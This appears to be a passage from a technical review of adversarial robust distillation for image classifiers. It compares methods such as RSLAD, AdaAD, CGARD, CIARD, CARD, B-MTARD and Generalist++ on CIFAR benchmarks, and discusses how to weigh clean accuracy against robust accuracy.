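RSLAD's attack picks version A because the student does worst on it. AdaAD's attack picks version B because the teacher is nearly as uncertain as the student on version A, which leaves little to correct. AdaAD's examples don't have to fool the student, and Huang and colleagues argue that training can therefore use a larger bound without overwhelming a small network.

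Lee and Chung's results don't suggest that AdaAD's preference for version B does harm when the teacher is too confident, even though version A resembles the transferable examples they linked to successful distillation. With the Gowal teacher, AdaAD's ResNet-18 student scored 43.27% under AutoAttack, 2.7 points more than RSLAD's. With the Bartoldson teacher, the two students scored almost the same.

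AdaAD's attack takes longer because each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the large teacher as well as the student. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) reports that robustness dropped significantly when an ordinary PGD attack on the student replaced AdaAD's attack. Adding the paper's own loss term, IGDM, more than made up for the drop, and training was still faster than with AdaAD. The teacher's behaviour around an image is evidently useful, but the student can learn it through the loss instead of the attack.

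*MMARD* (2025) also changes the attack to produce examples closer to the teacher's decision boundary. Its attack improved both clean and robust accuracy when combined with the losses of ARD and IAD. Clean accuracy reached 85.79% and 85.45% respectively, both higher than the robust teacher's 84.92%.

### Adding inputs that favour the teacher

The region around an image also contains altered versions that the teacher finds easier than the original. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, use these as a second source of labels. Their method, CGARD, searches for two altered images at once, x′ for the student and x″ for the teacher:

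1. Start both from the clean image plus a tiny random change.
2. Move both images in the directions that increase the mismatch between the student's output on x′ and the teacher's output on x″, and keep them within the attack bound.
3. Check the teacher's cross-entropy on x″. If it is higher than on the clean image, reset x″ to the clean image.
4. Repeat from step 2, for ten steps in all.

The student then learns from

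0.3 × KL(T(x″) ‖ S(x′)) + 0.7 × KL(T(x′) ‖ S(x′))

The motivation is a bound on how far an attacker must change an image to flip the teacher's answer. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability p, and no logit changes faster than a rate L, the change must be at least

ln(p / (1 − p)) / (2L)

This simplifies the paper's expression. The bound grows with p and is positive only if p is above one half. It describes the teacher's stability but does not imply that the student will become more robust.

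Both terms of the loss use the same student output, so together they train the student to match a mixture of the two teacher outputs. If the teacher gives cat, dog and truck probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 on x′, and 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 on x″, the student's target is 0.71, 0.21 and 0.07. The favourable input, x″, moves the target towards the correct class, much as mixing in some of the hard label would.

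The table compares CGARD with RSLAD and AdaAD, using Li and colleagues' reproductions and the same WideResNet teacher for each dataset. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Student and dataset | RSLAD | AdaAD | CGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.98% / 51.49% | 84.28% / 52.02% | 82.96% / 52.46% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 83.11% / 50.28% | 83.86% / 49.95% | 82.19% / 50.86% |
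| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 56.55% / 28.00% | 58.91% / 27.80% | 56.93% / 28.49% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 56.78% / 26.94% | 57.95% / 25.55% | 56.79% / 27.66% |

AdaAD has the highest clean accuracy in every row, but it beats RSLAD under AutoAttack in only one. Its original paper reports 54.23% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so its results depend on the teacher and training settings.

CGARD beats the better of the two earlier methods by 0.44 to 0.72 points under AutoAttack. These gaps are close to the sampling error of a single test, and the paper reports no repeated runs. However, CGARD leads in all four settings, which makes pure chance less likely. Its clean accuracy is 1.2 to 2.0 points lower than AdaAD's.

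In the ablation, a ResNet-18 trained with either term alone reached about 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly below AdaAD. Training with both terms gave 52.46%. Finding the teacher's input first and then attacking the student gave 51.01%, but clean accuracy was 1.29 points higher. This variant also builds the teacher's input differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of searching jointly.

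### Retraining the teacher along the way

*CIARD* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) updates the robust teacher as the attacks on the student change. It uses a clean and a robust teacher, as B-MTARD does, and leaves both unchanged for the first 50 of 300 epochs. It then trains the robust teacher on the current adversarial examples with hard labels, at a learning rate of 0.00001.

CIARD also subtracts a "push" term from the student's loss, which lowers the loss when the student differs from the clean teacher on adversarial examples that the clean teacher misclassifies. This term doesn't favor the correct class. If the clean teacher classifies an attacked image of a cat as a dog, the student can move away from that answer by predicting either cat or truck, so the robust teacher's term has to guide it toward cat.

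For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, retraining the teacher raised clean accuracy from 87.76% to 88.63% and accuracy under PGD from 53.84% to 54.03%. Adding the push term raised them further, to 88.86% and 54.54%. Lu and colleagues also observed that the clean teacher's accuracy on the student's adversarial examples rose during training. The teacher's parameters were frozen, so the examples must have become less harmful to it.

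Compared with B-MTARD, nearly all the improvement is in clean accuracy:

| Student and dataset | B-MTARD, clean | CIARD, clean | B-MTARD, PGD | CIARD, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 88.20% | 88.87% | 51.68% | 51.70% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 89.09% | 89.51% | 47.56% | 47.67% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 65.08% | 65.73% | 28.50% | 28.05% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 66.13% | 66.72% | 28.47% | 27.02% |

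The evaluation does not include AutoAttack, which makes even the small gains under PGD uncertain.

### Using the student to refine the teacher

CARD, by the group behind CGARD, reverses the direction of teaching for part of the training. It has three stages:

1. Train the student with an existing method, usually AdaAD.
2. Freeze the student and train the teacher on the student's outputs for 20 epochs.
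3. Freeze the refined teacher and train the same student for another 30 epochs.

The second stage uses two kinds of altered image to train the teacher. The first is an "inverse" adversarial example, changed to make the student more accurate. The teacher learns to match the student's output on this example when given the clean image. The second is changed to make the teacher's output differ as much as possible from the student's output on the clean image. The teacher learns to give that same student output when shown the altered image.

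A weaker student could easily pass its mistakes on to the teacher, but Li and colleagues prove a condition under which it doesn't. Let m be the student's probability for the correct class minus its highest probability for any other class. If m is positive and the teacher's output ends up within m²/2 of the student's, measured by KL divergence, the teacher also predicts the correct class. If the student gives the correct class 0.7 and the others 0.2 and 0.1, m is 0.5 and the limit is 0.125. If m is only 0.1, the limit falls to 0.005. The theorem does not guarantee that the teacher will improve.

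On CIFAR-100, a MobileNetV2 student trained with CARD reached 26.40% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 25.55% with AdaAD. Extra training with the unchanged teacher gave 26.15%, so longer training accounted for 0.60 points of the 0.85-point gain and refining the teacher for 0.25. Refining the teacher improved clean accuracy more, from 57.09% with extra training alone to 58.24% with CARD.

Li and colleagues also varied what the teacher learned from in the second stage. The results are for a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-100, after the third stage:

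| Source of the teacher's targets | Student, clean | Student, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| No refinement, extra student training only | 58.48% | 27.92% |
| Hard labels | 61.85% | 23.64% |
| Teacher's own outputs on inverse examples | 61.49% | 26.74% |
| Student's clean outputs | 58.76% | 27.96% |
| Student's clean and inverse outputs (CARD) | 59.66% | 28.19% |

In CARD, refining the teacher with hard labels lowered the student's robustness by more than four points. This is probably because hard labels make the teacher more confident, whereas refining it with the student's outputs keeps its targets easy enough for the student to match. Measuring the refined teachers' entropies would test this explanation, but CARD does not report them. CIARD also retrains its teacher with hard labels but has no similar drop, possibly because CARD's initial learning rate for the teacher is 2,000 times as high.

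### Should a confident teacher count for more or less?

IAD and MMT-ARD rely more on a teacher when it is confident, whereas SAAD, the entropy-weighting method from the previous section, relies on it less. The rules seem to contradict each other, but they measure different things. Suppose the correct answer is cat, and the teacher gives one of four outputs for cat, dog and truck:

| Teacher's output | IAD's score α | MMT-ARD's confidence | SAAD's weight |
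|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 (confident and right) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 (unsure and right) | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 (unsure and wrong) | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 (confident and wrong) | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

IAD and SAAD both give their lowest or joint lowest score to the confident mistake. They differ on the confident, correct output in the first row, which IAD treats as the best guidance available. SAAD treats it as a label that the student may be able to match only by memorising, a particular danger for images in the robustly unlearnable set.

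Several of Lee and Chung's experiments distinguish the effect of a teacher's mistakes from the effect of correct outputs that the student can't follow. Mixing true labels into the Rebuffi teacher's outputs made them more accurate, but the student overfit more. If the teacher's mistakes had been the main problem, the true labels should have helped.

With teachers that had produced poor students, further training on only the non-transferable examples led to higher adversarial variance and more overfitting than training on only the transferable ones. This happened with the Bartoldson teacher even though the non-transferable group was more than nine times as large. That teacher was almost always right on the student's adversarial training examples, so its errors cannot explain much of the difference.

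Finally, they ran IAD and SAAD with the same teachers. Accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 was:

| Method | Bartoldson teacher | Gowal teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 41.66% | 40.79% |
| IAD | 41.80% | 40.70% |
| SAAD | 50.34% | 50.35% |

IAD could hardly have made a difference here, because α is close to 1 and the self-consistency term nearly disappears when the teacher is confident and right almost everywhere. The comparison also overstates the benefit of SAAD's entropy weights, which account for only about two points of its lead with the Gowal teacher.

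The right remedy therefore depends on the teacher. The teachers that Zhu and colleagues used were no larger than their students and made more and more mistakes on the student's adversarial examples, so a reliability score had at least some errors to detect. The strongest public teachers make few mistakes on those examples, and their more likely problem is excessive confidence. Measuring a teacher's accuracy and entropy on the student's adversarial examples would show whether mistakes or excessive confidence is more common.

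SAAD's weights are also limited, since they treat the two unsure outputs in the table alike. A rule could use both measures, for instance by correcting the teacher's mistakes first and then weighting by entropy. DGAD's label swap would fit easily into such a rule, because exchanging two probabilities leaves the entropy unchanged. For the same reason, though, the swap alone turns a confident mistake into an equally confident correct label, which may be no easier for the student to learn.

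## Is equal learning the right aim?

A deployed classifier usually can't tell whether someone has tampered with an image, so it has to handle both clean and adversarial inputs. Most of its inputs will probably be clean, and *Robust Alignment* warns that the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training makes a model worse for ordinary users and discourages adoption. Fixed loss weights can also leave one skill undertrained, because suitable weights depend on the dataset, the student and the teachers. These are good reasons to keep track of both skills, but they don't show that a student should learn them equally.

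"Equal" can also mean different things. B-MTARD's loss balancing is meant to equalise the relative losses, but Zhao and colleagues judge the result by the plain average of clean and robust accuracy. By that measure, a student with 100% clean and 36% robust accuracy scores the same as one with 68% on both.

Good loss weights are often far from equal. MMT-ARD did well with six times as much weight on the robust teacher, and SAAD's clean term helped only when its weight was small. *MMARD* rejects balance as an aim, arguing that a two-teacher method that lowers robust accuracy has no advantage where robustness is required.

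### How much should robustness count?

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 student trained with B-MTARD reaches 88.20% clean accuracy and 47.44% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.99% and 50.98% for RSLAD. B-MTARD is 4.21 points ahead on clean images and 3.54 behind under attack. Averaging the two accuracies with equal weight gives 67.82% for B-MTARD and 67.49% for RSLAD.

If robust accuracy has weight r and clean accuracy has weight 1 − r, the two students tie when

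(1 − r) × 4.21 = r × 3.54

r = 4.21 / (4.21 + 3.54) = 0.54

RSLAD is therefore better when robustness gets more than about 54% of the weight. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18, with 94.57% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, is better than B-MTARD when robustness gets less than about 12%.

The table shows the same calculation for all three datasets in Zhao and colleagues' comparison of ten methods. The rival is the first method to overtake B-MTARD as the weight on robustness increases. Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

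| Dataset | B-MTARD | Rival | B-MTARD's lead at equal weights | Robust weights at which B-MTARD is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.20% / 47.44% | RSLAD, 83.99% / 50.98% | 0.33 points | 12% to 54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.08% / 23.98% | RSLAD, 58.25% / 26.50% | 2.15 points | 30% to 73% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 56.81% / 17.71% | ARD, 53.22% / 19.91% | 0.69 points | 32% to 62% |

For MobileNetV2 students, the upper limits are 51%, 75% and 64%.

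On Tiny ImageNet, B-MTARD beats RSLAD's accuracy of 48.78% on clean images and 17.11% under AutoAttack. But RSLAD is ahead under the Carlini–Wagner attack and under PGD, where it scores 25.00% to B-MTARD's 23.93%. RSLAD's AutoAttack result looks unusual, and ARD is the harder method to beat there. RSLAD's accuracy falls by 3.8 points between the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, while ARD's falls by only 1.5.

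The CIFAR-10 limit of 54% is approximate. The standard error of the difference between two independent robust accuracies on 10,000 images is about 0.7 points, and a change of that size would move the limit down to 50% or up to 60%. The limit also depends on the attack. Under 20-step PGD it rises to 63%, and ABSLD, another distillation method, replaces RSLAD as the first method to overtake B-MTARD.

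The right weight depends on how often attacks happen and how much damage they do. Suppose a share s of images are attacked, and a mistake on one of them costs k times as much as a mistake on a clean image. The weight on robustness should then be

r = ks / (1 − s + ks)

If 5% of images are attacked, B-MTARD is the best of the ten methods on CIFAR-10 when k is between about 2.6 and 23. Ordinary training is better below that range, and RSLAD is better above it. Equal weights would be right at k = 19, which might suit some applications but is not an obvious default.

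Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, use the harmonic mean instead. For clean accuracy c and robust accuracy a, it is

2ca / (c + a)

They prefer it because it penalises a model that gives up robustness to raise its clean accuracy. Near clean accuracy c and robust accuracy a, one point of robust accuracy counts as much as (c/a)² points of clean accuracy. This gives robust accuracy a weight of about 75% for the CIFAR-10 students in the table and 86% for the CIFAR-100 students.

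Under AutoAttack, B-MTARD has a lower harmonic mean than its rival on all three datasets: 61.70 against 63.45 on CIFAR-10, 35.05 against 36.43 on CIFAR-100, and 27.00 against 28.98 on Tiny ImageNet (calculated from Zhao and colleagues' accuracies). Which method scores higher therefore depends on the average used.

### Moving along a trade-off or improving it

A method improves the trade-off if it raises either clean or robust accuracy without lowering the other. B-MTARD improves it over MTARD on CIFAR-10, where the ResNet-18 student gains 0.84 points on clean images and 1.26 under AutoAttack. Compared with RSLAD, B-MTARD gains clean accuracy but loses robustness.

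Giving up some robustness for clean accuracy can still be worthwhile if the older method would lose more robustness for the same gain. Most methods have a setting that trades one for the other. In B-MTARD, for example, raising the exponent β from 1 to 4 increases clean accuracy by 0.9 points and lowers accuracy under PGD by 1.7. A fair test would train RSLAD with a range of weights on the clean examples and measure its robustness when its clean accuracy reaches 88%. Zhao and colleagues compare only one setting of each competing method.

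A much easier baseline to beat is a random choice, for each image, between the RSLAD student and an ordinarily trained one. Using the ordinary student about 40% of the time would match B-MTARD's clean accuracy, but robust accuracy would be only about 31%. B-MTARD's robust accuracy is 47.44%, so randomly mixing these two students can't match it on both measures. A well-tuned RSLAD would be a stronger baseline.

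There is some evidence that adversarial training gives up clean accuracy unnecessarily. In an experiment with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, *Robust Alignment* identified "boundary" images, which the model classifies correctly but which an attack can flip with a tenth of the usual bound. Weakening or removing the training attack on these images hardly changed the model's robustness, and a suitably weak attack raised clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images seriously damaged robustness. The experiment used hard labels and no teacher, but it suggests that a student could recover some clean accuracy with little loss of robustness by changing which images are attacked at full strength during training, which reweighting a whole loss can't do.

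### Adding B-MTARD's balancing to another method

Takahashi and colleagues tested B-MTARD's balancing outside the method it was designed for. They started from information bottleneck distillation (IBD), an earlier method with one robust teacher. An information bottleneck keeps what a network's inner features Z reveal about the label Y and discards the rest of what they reveal about the image X:

maximise I(Z; Y) − β I(X; Z)

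where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Mutual information is hard to compute in a large network, so IBD uses two substitutes. For the label term, the student matches the teacher's soft labels. For the compression term, its inner features match the robust teacher's on adversarial examples, with learned "attention" weights that determine how strongly each student layer should match each teacher layer.

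Takahashi and colleagues add a clean teacher in two ways. Double distillation uses it only for soft labels:

loss = 0.1 × CE(T₁(x), S(x)) + 0.9 × CE(T₂(x′), S(x′)) + 0.8 × feature mismatch with T₂

As before, T₁ is the clean teacher and T₂ is the robust one. Joint distillation also matches the clean teacher's features on clean images, with the same weights of 0.1 and 0.9 for the two feature terms. The student is a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, and both CIFAR-10 teachers are WideResNet-34-10s.

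They then replaced the fixed weights with B-MTARD's adjustable ones and added a temperature adjustment. The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Harmonic mean, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBD | 83.62% | 54.69% | 51.78% | 63.96 |
| Double distillation | 84.08% | 54.71% | 51.69% | 64.02 |
| Double, with balancing | 85.12% | 54.40% | 50.37% | 63.29 |
| Joint distillation | 84.02% | 54.77% | 51.89% | 64.16 |
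| Joint, with balancing | 86.77% | 52.55% | 47.14% | 61.09 |

Balancing favoured clean examples in both methods. It raised the clean accuracy of joint distillation by 2.75 points and lowered its AutoAttack accuracy by 4.75 points. Takahashi and colleagues therefore left it out of their main methods.

Under AutoAttack, balancing worsens results even by Zhao and colleagues' own measure, the equally weighted average of clean and robust accuracy. The average falls by 0.14 points for double distillation and 1.00 for joint distillation. Under PGD, it rises by 0.37 and 0.27 points respectively, so researchers who tested only with PGD could have concluded that balancing helped.

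Much of the shift probably comes from the starting weight on the clean loss, which is 0.1 in the unbalanced methods. B-MTARD's formula would settle at that weight only if the relative clean loss were a ninth of the relative adversarial loss. In the earlier example, the relative cross-entropies were 0.28 and 0.64, so the clean weight would settle at 0.30, three times its original value. Joint distillation also applies the clean weight to the clean teacher's features, which may be why that method shifted further.

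The temperature adjustment is not the one in B-MTARD, at least as Takahashi and colleagues print it. The two rules for the clean teacher's temperature are:

B-MTARD: τ₁ ← τ₁ − 0.001 × sign[H(T₁(x)) − H(T₂(x′))]

Takahashi and colleagues: τ₁ ← τ₁ − 0.001 × sign[H(T₁(x)) − H(S(x))]

B-MTARD compares the two teachers' entropies with each other, whereas the printed rule compares each teacher's entropy with the student's on the same kind of image. Suppose the clean and robust teachers have entropies of 0.05 and 0.96, and the student has 0.30 on clean images and 1.20 on adversarial ones. B-MTARD would raise the clean teacher's temperature and lower the robust teacher's. The printed rule would raise both and stop once the teachers' entropies reached 0.30 and 1.20, still 0.90 apart.

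The printed rule also has no fixed target, because the student's entropy depends on the teachers it is learning from. If the experiments used the printed rule, they tested B-MTARD's loss weights together with a different temperature control. If the rule is a misprint, they tested both of B-MTARD's controls. In either case, the result shows that the balancing can make a working two-teacher method less robust, but not which part of the balancing causes the drop.

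The clean teacher itself brought only small gains. On CIFAR-100, joint distillation scored 59.45% on clean images and 28.79% under AutoAttack, compared with 58.28% and 29.04% for IBD. On CIFAR-10, joint distillation's advantage depends partly on the settings. Takahashi and colleagues also tried adversarial weights of 0.85 and 0.95, and IBD had its best AutoAttack accuracy, 52.07%, at 0.85, with 83.65% on clean images. The harmonic mean of those two accuracies is 64.19, slightly above joint distillation's best of 64.16.

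The gains also depend on the student's size. For a student with 21 million parameters, joint distillation gave 1.15 points more clean accuracy than IBD and 0.16 points less accuracy under AutoAttack. For a student with 1 million parameters, clean accuracy was 0.69 points higher than IBD's and AutoAttack accuracy was 0.74 points lower. This suggests that small students, which most need distillation, have the least capacity to learn from a second teacher. Joint distillation also took about 1.5 times as long to train as IBD, which took 260 minutes.

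### Training the two skills separately

Another approach gives each skill its own network. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, train one network on clean images and another of the same architecture on adversarial images, both with hard labels and no teacher. They combine the two by averaging their parameters:

1. Train the two networks independently for the first 75 of 120 epochs.
2. After every training step, move a third, "global" network slightly towards a weighted average of the other two:

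   θ ← 0.999 θ + 0.001 × [γ θₐ + (1 − γ) θ_c]

θₐ and θ_c are the parameters of the adversarial and clean networks, and γ is the adversarial network's share. From epoch 75, the method copies the global network's parameters back into both networks every five epochs, then lets them specialise again. It keeps only the global network at the end.

The copying matters because two networks that have drifted far apart usually can't be averaged into a working one. But in tests of a version with three networks, copying every epoch left the networks too little time to specialise and lowered clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues got the best balance by starting with γ at 1 and reducing it late in training.

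The ResNet-18 results are below, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under AutoAttack second.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images only | 84.32% / 44.37% | 60.10% / 23.87% |
| One network, equal clean and adversarial losses | 87.34% / 40.06% | 60.87% / 19.17% |
| Separate networks, averaged | 89.09% / 46.07% | 62.97% / 23.96% |

Averaging separate networks beat both alternatives on both measures, although on CIFAR-100 it was only slightly more robust than adversarial training. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, with an attack bound of 4/255, averaging also raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 64.02% to 65.48% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.96% to 35.88%.

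The middle row supports part of the case for balance, since fixed equal weights lower robustness by four to five points. But the remedy in the last row lets each network follow its own gradient and use its own learning rate, with no attempt to make learning equal.

Separation may not account for all of the improvement. The global network's parameters are also averaged over training, which can improve robustness by itself, as it did for IGDM in Lee and Chung's experiments. A control that averaged the jointly trained network's parameters in the same way would distinguish the two effects. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the global network's error, but they assume the loss is convex in the parameters, which isn't true for deep networks.

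The number of skills to learn can grow. Wang and colleagues trained a third network against attacks that limit the total squared change to an image instead of the change to each colour value. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under that kind of AutoAttack from 58.11% to 63.40%, but clean accuracy fell from 89.09% to 88.03% and accuracy under the usual AutoAttack fell from 46.07% to 43.23%. "Equal learning" would therefore also depend on which attacks are included.

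It is also possible to keep two finished classifiers and mix their outputs. *MixedNUTS* (2024) describes the basic rule, which gives the robust classifier's probabilities a weight of at least one half:

mixed output = (1 − α) × clean classifier's output + α × robust classifier's output

If α were below one half, an attack that made the clean classifier assign probability 1 to a wrong class would always make the combined prediction wrong, whatever the robust classifier's output. At α = 0.6, the combined prediction is still correct if the robust classifier's probability for the correct class exceeds its probability for the wrong one by more than 0.67.

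In the three cases tested in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023), mixing halved the robust classifier's error on clean images and kept 80% of its accuracy under attack. The user can change α after training, so nobody has to decide in advance how much robustness matters. However, every image has to pass through two networks, which is a serious drawback on the small devices that robust distillation is meant for.

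### Which comparisons are fair?

The comparison between B-MTARD and RSLAD is fairly well matched. Both use the same robust teacher, although B-MTARD also has a clean teacher, and Zhao and colleagues choose both checkpoints by weighted robust accuracy. They train B-MTARD for 300 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and keep RSLAD's original settings. Choosing RSLAD's checkpoint differently would barely affect the result on CIFAR-10. Zi and colleagues chose theirs by accuracy under PGD and got 83.38% clean accuracy and 51.49% under AutoAttack, which again gives a break-even weight of 54%. Choosing B-MTARD's checkpoint for robustness might change the break-even weight more.

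The other comparisons match less closely:

| Comparison | Teachers | Training length | Checkpoint selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double and joint distillation with IBD | Clean teacher added | Not reported | Not reported |
| *Generalist++* with adversarial training | None | 120 epochs on CIFAR | Not reported |
| *CIARD* with B-MTARD | *CIARD* retrains its robust teacher | 300 epochs for both | Weighted robust accuracy for B-MTARD |
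| *MMARD* with MTARD | MTARD adds a clean teacher | 300 epochs for MTARD | PGD for *MMARD*, weighted robust accuracy for MTARD |

The last row matters for *MMARD*'s criticism of two-teacher methods. *MMARD*'s CIFAR-100 table repeats MTARD's published results, which come from checkpoints chosen partly for clean accuracy, but *MMARD* chooses its own checkpoints only for robustness. That difference alone would make MTARD look less robust.

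The best settings for IBD and joint distillation also differ in regularisation and in the number of attack steps (20 for IBD and 10 for joint distillation). The balanced and unbalanced versions are more closely matched because they share the same teachers and basic loss.

B-MTARD's 0.33-point lead also disappears in Takahashi and colleagues' results. On CIFAR-10, they list B-MTARD at 89.52% clean accuracy and 45.12% under AutoAttack, and RSLAD at 83.40% and 51.49%. At equal weights, RSLAD leads by 67.45% to 67.32%, and the break-even weight falls to 49%. On CIFAR-100, the break-even weight falls from 73% to 57%.

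Comparisons across papers are even riskier when the teachers differ. In Lee and Chung's experiments, changing only the teacher made RSLAD's accuracy under AutoAttack range from 40.57% to 52.21%, a spread more than three times the gap between RSLAD and B-MTARD. *Generalist++* trains without a teacher for fewer than half as many epochs as B-MTARD, and its equally weighted score on CIFAR-10 is within a quarter of a point of B-MTARD's. But a difference that small can't show which method is better when the setups differ so much.
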